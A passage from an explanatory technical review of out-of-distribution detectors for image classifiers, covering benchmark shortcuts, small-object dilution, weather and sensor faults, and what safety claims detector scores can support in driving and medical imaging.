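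*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the most controlled of the new benchmarks. A single camera photographed 3.1 million small objects in 444 classes as they fell through an industrial sorting machine, always against the same blue background. The familiar classes are foods, such as seven kinds of almond product or twelve varieties of wheat. Other foods serve as near OOD images, and objects such as glass, stones and cigarette butts serve as far ones. Reviewers checked 63,936 images and found only 25 with unexpected objects.

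Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the background reveals the class. A network trained on the almond images classified 95.6% of them correctly. When the researchers covered the almonds with plain blue and trained a new network on what remained, its accuracy was 18.8%, close to guessing. However, this test only compares familiar classes with each other, so it doesn't rule out cues that separate familiar objects from unfamiliar ones. For example, the camera settings suit food, so glass and other non-food objects can come out overexposed or full of reflections, which a detector could use. The same cue would be available in a real sorting machine, so relying on it may be reasonable.

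Far results predict near results well on this benchmark. Across the 22 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the rank correlation is 0.87, and it is still 0.81 without the three detectors whose near AUROC is below 0.70. Something about these images or classifiers other than the identical camera and background probably contributes. The benchmark also has an "extreme" group of ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other datasets, which lack the blue background, and the ranking on those still has a correlation of 0.79 with the near ranking.

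Detectors don't always use an obvious low-level difference, even on the extreme group. The Gram detector separated these photographs from the food almost perfectly, but the energy detector scored only 0.693. Another detector, ATS, ranked second on this group with 0.998 but eighteenth on the near group with 0.764.

### How to check a reported score

Anyone with the detector's code and both datasets can run five fairly cheap checks on a high AUROC from a far pair.

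1. Test the pair in both directions, training on each dataset in turn. If the two AUROCs add up to about 1, as they nearly do for likelihood on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the training data hardly matter. A sum close to 2 means that they do matter, but not that the detector recognises content.

2. Run a baseline that sees only low-level statistics, such as file size, smoothness or a colour histogram. Count an AUROC of 0.08 as 0.92, because the aim is to learn how much the statistic reveals. If the baseline matches the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that it recognises content, although it may do so. If the baseline is close to 0.5, that statistic alone cannot explain the score, but others might.

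3. Resize both datasets alike. A large drop, like DiffPath's on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, means that the score came mostly from image preparation. An unchanged score clears this step of the preparation, but not any resizing by the people who built the datasets.

4. Match the datasets on complexity. Sort the images into narrow bands of compressed file size, keep equal numbers from both datasets in each band, and recompute the AUROC. File size alone should now score about 0.5. If the detector's score falls towards 0.5 too, it probably depended on complexity. If it holds up, the detector uses something else, which could be content but also colour or texture. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this check discards many images and leaves mostly plain photographs and cluttered house numbers, so the result may not apply to typical images.

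5. Add a near pair, preferably with classes held out from the training dataset. A detector that does well on both pairs has much better evidence that it recognises new content. If it does well only on the far pair, it may rely on a shortcut, or it may recognise content but only when the difference is large. The baseline and the matched images can help to tell these apart. If it does well only on the near pair, it may have the far datasets in reverse order, and nobody should assume that it will catch the easy cases.

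## What the shortcuts mean for hazards met in operation

A detector can recognise new content on a benchmark and still be a poor safety mechanism. In a car or a hospital, it must raise an alarm when the perception system is about to make a mistake. Unfamiliar content is an unreliable sign of this, because the system handles many unfamiliar images correctly and makes many mistakes on familiar ones.

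A detector that relies on low-level statistics would tend to miss an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary scene, such as a crate on a motorway, because the object hardly changes the statistics of the whole image. It would also tend to raise alarms over harmless changes of appearance, such as a new camera or a wet road, because these change the statistics everywhere. Missing an object can hurt people directly. False alarms make the system stop or hand over control unnecessarily, and operators who see many of them may start to ignore them.

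### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that such a monitor should be judged by how many of the model's errors it catches, not by how well it recognises images from another dataset. They call detecting these errors out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct, so the scope changes whenever the model does.

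One study examined how much a perfect OOD detector, one that flags every OOD image and no familiar one, would help. It used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with nine OOD sets for each. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to mislead the classifier.

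When images came from new classes, every prediction the perfect detector rejected was wrong, because a classifier can only assign classes it already has. But in the median experiment the detector caught less than 93% of the errors, and the rest were ordinary mistakes on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share of the errors, and many of the predictions it rejected were correct.

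Their brightness example shows both problems. A CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 93.7% of the original images and 80.4% of moderately brightened copies. Given equal numbers of each, a perfect OOD detector would flag every brightened copy, and so reject about four correct predictions for every error it caught. It would also miss the errors on the original images, which are about a quarter of the total.

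Assuming equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images overstates how much a detector would help when new classes are rare. If one image in a thousand showed a new class and the classifier were wrong on 6.3% of the others, it would make about 64 errors per thousand images. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the error on the new class.

Counting the classifier errors a detector catches treats them all alike, but mistaking a cat for a dog may be harmless, while the one error on an unknown object may be the one that matters. A real system would need to weight errors by their consequences, which takes more work. Even the simple count changes which detector looks best, though. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on how well they caught classifier errors and how well they caught OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose features fall outside the range seen in training,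 clearly caught the largest share of the errors but did not stand out in this way at catching OOD images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a later paper on choosing alarm thresholds, also judges a monitor by the classifier errors it catches.

### An object covering 1% of the image

A small object has little influence on a score averaged over the whole image, such as bits per dimension. Suppose an unfamiliar object covers 1% of an image and a generative model needs 3 extra bits for every pixel value there. The score for the whole image rises by

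$$0.01 \times 3 = 0.03 \text{ bits per dimension}.$$

Adding the object shifts a scene's score by less than half the difference between new CIFAR-10 images and training images under the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, which was 0.08 bits per dimension. Ordinary variation between scenes can easily hide a shift that small. If the scores of ordinary scenes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, adding the object to every scene would give an AUROC of only 0.517.

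Three extra bits may also be an overestimate. A plain cardboard box can be easier to predict than the rough asphalt it covers, in which case the box would lower the score and make the scene look more familiar.

Real road hazards often fill less than 1% of the image. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares several driving benchmarks and reports that unexpected objects fill 0.12% of the pixels in Lost and Found, a collection of German street scenes with small obstacles on the road. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, that is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. With the same 3 extra bits, such an object would move the average by 0.0036 bits.

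This calculation doesn't apply directly to detectors built on classifier features. But convolutional classifiers usually average their late features over all positions in the image, which may dilute a small object's effect in a similar way.

### Blurred, foggy and noisy images

Damage to the whole image is not diluted, but it can push a score in the wrong direction. Likelihood, for example, was higher for blurred photographs than for clean ones. The table adds three other scores to the likelihood results that Bomatter and colleagues got on the damaged photographs of CIFAR-10-C. All four scores use the same flow-matching model, and the figures are AUROCs for separating damaged images from clean ones.

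| Damage | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Defocus | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 19 kinds | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

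A likelihood monitor on a car would be least likely to raise an alarm when the lens was out of focus or fog hid the road. Its perfect score on noise raises its average to 0.59, so someone who saw only the average might think the monitor was weak but still more likely to raise an alarm in hazardous conditions than in normal ones.

SITN tests whether the noise that the flow maps an image to looks random, and its score never falls below 0.60. It does worst on low contrast and fog, and DoSE beats it on low contrast and Gaussian blur. SITN is also the worst of the four methods on Gaussian noise. Because it has trouble with large plain backgrounds, it might also wrongly flag images with a clear sky.

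Whether a high score in this table is good depends on how the damage affects perception. JPEG compression often leaves an image easy to recognise, so an AUROC of 0.97 could mean many needless alarms. Bomatter and colleagues pooled five severity levels, and their test includes no classifier whose errors one could count.

### Pen marks, colour charts and the invisible gorilla

Colour can also determine whether a detector flags a small foreign object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors find an artefact more easily when it resembles the part of the image the classifier attends to. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

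Their main data are from ISIC, a public collection of photographs of skin lesions. They trained classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on 25,266 images without rulers, ink or colour charts. The unfamiliar images were 2,358 with pen marks on the skin and 8,964 with colour charts beside the lesion. They labelled these artefacts by colour and measured how far each colour was from the average lesion colour, a reddish brown. Red ink and red, orange or yellow charts counted as similar, while green, purple or black ink and green, blue, black or grey charts counted as dissimilar. They left out charts covering 10% or more of the image, which were easy to detect in any colour.

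The images with differently coloured charts might also differ in other ways. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts without changing their texture, turning the similar ones black and giving the dissimilar ones the colour of a lesion.

The study covered 40 detectors in 3,795 configurations on seven benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays and photographs of metal nuts and pills. On the original ISIC images, when the artefact did not resemble the lesion, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for the 17 feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for the 13 confidence-based detectors. It fell by 6.5 points for the five methods that change the classifier's training and 6.8 points for the five that use a separate model. Only one detector, which measures how badly a diffusion model reconstructs an image, showed no drop on any of the three ISIC tests.

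Averaging their published AUROCs separately for each test gives a different picture of the two largest groups:

| ISIC test | Drop for feature-based detectors | Drop for confidence-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pen marks | 12.1 points | 1.0 |
| Colour charts | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Recoloured charts | 3.7 | 4.2 |

The two groups of detectors differ only on the pen marks. The supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists 22 images marked only in red ink, compared with 1,481 in purple and 839 in black. The researchers trained 25 networks for each test, but training more networks cannot make up for having so few images. The evidence that feature-based detectors lose much more performance is therefore rather weak. The evidence for the effect itself is stronger, because both groups also lose a few points on the recoloured charts.

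The chest X-rays are the most direct evidence that the classifier's task matters. The classifiers learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray. Anthony and colleagues added a small square covering 1% of each test image and scored the images by Mahalanobis distance. AUROC fell by an average of 6.3% as the squares went from bright to dark. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares were easier to detect than bright ones, and AUROC fell by 4.3% as the squares went from dark to bright.

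Feature-based detectors may respond weakly to colour changes because many of them give less weight to feature directions in which the training images already vary a lot. With Mahalanobis distance, for example, a shift of 6 units along a direction adds 36 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 1, but only 4 if it is 9. The directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours tended to have high variance (a rank correlation of 0.47), so even a large colour change may add little to the score.

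Some artefacts that detectors overlook also mislead the classifier. Its accuracy was 20 points lower on images with purple ink than on familiar images, and 9 points lower on images with black ink.

Anthony and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. Strong jitter shrank the gap between similar and dissimilar ink from 15.5 to 10.3 points for a nearest-neighbour detector, but widened it from 6.0 to 9.8 for a detector named CoP. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on familiar images by 5.5 points.

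The second remedy removes the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features before scoring them. The researchers found these directions using the colour charts, then tested the method on the pen marks, where it notably reduced the gap for several feature-based detectors. It seems more promising than jitter, but finding the directions requires examples of unfamiliar artefacts in both kinds of colour. An artefact with an unusual shape or texture might require removing other directions.

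The choice of network layer can hide the effect. The supplement shows that at some layers Mahalanobis distance detects red ink no better than purple or black. A hospital that tested its detector at one of these layers would see no problem, even though the detector might do poorly on all three colours.

### Unexpected objects on the road

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists lost cargo, wildlife and debris among the things a car must react to even if they were absent from its training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitors that give one score to the whole camera image can detect such objects.

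The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. The unfamiliar ones included Lost and Found, Cityscapes scenes into which an image generator had inserted objects, and Cityscapes scenes with synthetic fog or rain. Some of the monitors used the outputs, features or gradients of a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Others fitted a normalizing flow to features from a pretrained network. The AUROCs were:

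| Monitor | Lost and Found | Inserted objects | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Flow on features from an ImageNet classifier | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Flow on features from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GradNorm comes close to making both operational errors. It detects fog and rain almost perfectly, whether or not they would cause the car to make mistakes, and it scores scenes with an inserted object as slightly more familiar than scenes without one. Keser and colleagues think it responds mainly to changes across the whole image.

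The best monitor uses Grounding DINO, an object detector trained on large collections of labelled and captioned images. These collections probably contain many of the objects that Cityscapes lacks, an advantage that a carmaker could also use. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scenes, the monitor still missed 16% of the Lost and Found images. It missed almost none of the images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, but 35% of the photographs of real rain.

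The 0.95 on Lost and Found is hard to interpret because the two datasets come from different drives. Keser and colleagues chose Lost and Found for its similar conditions, but a score for the whole image could still reflect differences in the streets, the light or the camera. A better control would compare the same street with and without the obstacle. The images with inserted objects come closer to this, although the image generator may have left its own traces.

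False alarms add up quickly on video. The Grounding DINO network processed about 16 images a second on the researchers' hardware. If it flags 5% of familiar images, it would flag about 49 frames a minute as a car drives down an ordinary street, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether their score relates to actual mistakes. They ran segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and kept only the quarter of the images that the monitor rated most familiar. For one network, this raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 43.6% to 49.4%, so the score carries some information about risk. But used as a yes-or-no alarm with the usual threshold, the monitor would have flagged practically every Indian image, even though the network still averaged 63% accuracy across the classes.

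### Scoring whole images or single pixels

Pixel-level scoring avoids the dilution. If the object in the earlier example has a score of its own, it stands out by the full 3 bits instead of 0.03. Pixel-level scores also give the object's location, which the car needs to steer around it.

Keser and colleagues prefer image-level scores for monitoring because pixel-level methods raise so many false alarms. A false alarm is much more likely somewhere among two million pixel scores than in a single score for the whole image. They also note that pixel-level methods usually train on examples of unfamiliar objects and get worse in unfamiliar surroundings, so the car would need another monitor to detect when they are unreliable.

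*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares nine methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 road images with unexpected objects. When set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels, the best method, OodDINO, wrongly flagged 2.1% of the ordinary ones, and an older method, PEBAL, flagged 44.6%. In an image the size of those in Cityscapes, 2.1% is about 44,000 pixels, more than 17 times the area of a typical Lost and Found obstacle. Software can discard scattered pixels, but a compact false region looks much like a real obstacle. The comparison with Lost and Found is only rough, because the objects in RoadAnomaly are much larger, filling almost 10% of the pixels.

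Pixel-level detectors can also mistake a new appearance for a new object. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained to flag unknown objects were also highly uncertain about cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. Networks trained to cope with new conditions instead often failed to flag unknown objects.

To remedy this, Gao and colleagues train a model on generated street scenes in which the weather and style change and an unknown object appears. The training raises the model's uncertainty on the unknown object and keeps it about the same for familiar objects in old and new styles. They report better results at both tasks than earlier methods. The generated scenes still depend on someone's choice of which changes are harmless.

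Bad weather makes the confusion worse. Xia and colleagues collected 468 road images with unexpected objects, 218 of them in conditions such as rain, darkness, fog or sandstorms, and found that leading pixel-level detectors did much worse on these images than on existing benchmarks. Their labelling rules come closer than most to defining a hazard. An object counts as an anomaly only if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, lies on the road or could move onto it, and is big or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. An unfamiliar billboard beside the road therefore does not count.

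### Where low-level statistics are the right signal

To catch some faults, a monitor should measure low-level statistics. A failing sensor may cover every image in noise. A software update may swap the red and blue channels, or make the system read medical scans on the wrong brightness scale. Such faults can spoil every prediction without introducing any new objects, and a detector trained to ignore appearance might overlook them. The histogram detector that Vasiliuk and colleagues tried on CT scans is useful here because it measures low-level statistics.

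Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, built a detector specifically for sensor faults. It splits an image into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blurring removes, then uses a flow to model the detail given the blurred version. Its score adds two distances from the training average, both in standard deviations. One is for the log-likelihood, and the other is for the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly small changes to the pixels would alter it:

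$$\text{score}(x) = \left|\frac{\log p(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right| + \left|\frac{\lVert\nabla_x \log p(x)\rVert - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right|$$

Because both distances are absolute values, the score can rise for blur as well as for noise. On CIFAR-10-C, its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for the mildest damage to 0.82 for the most severe. This increase is useful in a monitor because mild damage is less likely to cause errors. On a similar set of damaged ImageNet photographs, which includes fewer kinds of noise, the score's average AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.26 for the same model's likelihood. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood only when no fault other than noise is expected.

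Simpler checks may be enough for the crudest faults. A program can read an image's size and format from the file header. Upper and lower limits on brightness or compressed size would catch a blank frame, which a test for low likelihood under Glow would miss because Glow would assign the frame a high likelihood.

A far pair such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN is a reasonable minimum test for this kind of monitor. The two datasets differ in content, smoothness and colour, so a detector that cannot separate them has failed to use several obvious signals. Detectors don't always pass such tests, though they should be easy. Krumpl and colleagues conclude from their tests on food-sorting images that detecting even very different images remains an unsolved problem for current detectors.

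### Safety claims that a far-pair score can support

A good result on a far pair supports only the claim that the detector catches images from that other source when they are prepared in the same way. AUROC alone doesn't give the miss rate in use, which also depends on the threshold. Developers should therefore set the threshold on familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones the detector misses.

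If a detector flagged all 26,032 test images of house numbers in SVHN, its miss rate on images from that source would be below about 1 in 8,700, with 95% confidence. The detector would plausibly also flag images from a camera connected to the wrong feed, if the feed differed from the training images in similar ways. But the result gives no bound on the miss rate for images that differ in other ways, such as being rougher than the training images instead of smoother.

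Broader claims need tests that match them:

| Claim about the detector | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| It catches sensor faults | Damaged copies of familiar images, including blurred and blank ones |
| It notices an unfamiliar object in an ordinary scene | The same scenes with and without the object, at realistic sizes and in many colours |
| It stays quiet over harmless changes | Familiar objects in new conditions that the perception system handles correctly |
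| It catches the perception system's mistakes | The system's own errors, weighted by their consequences, in the mix of inputs it will meet in use |
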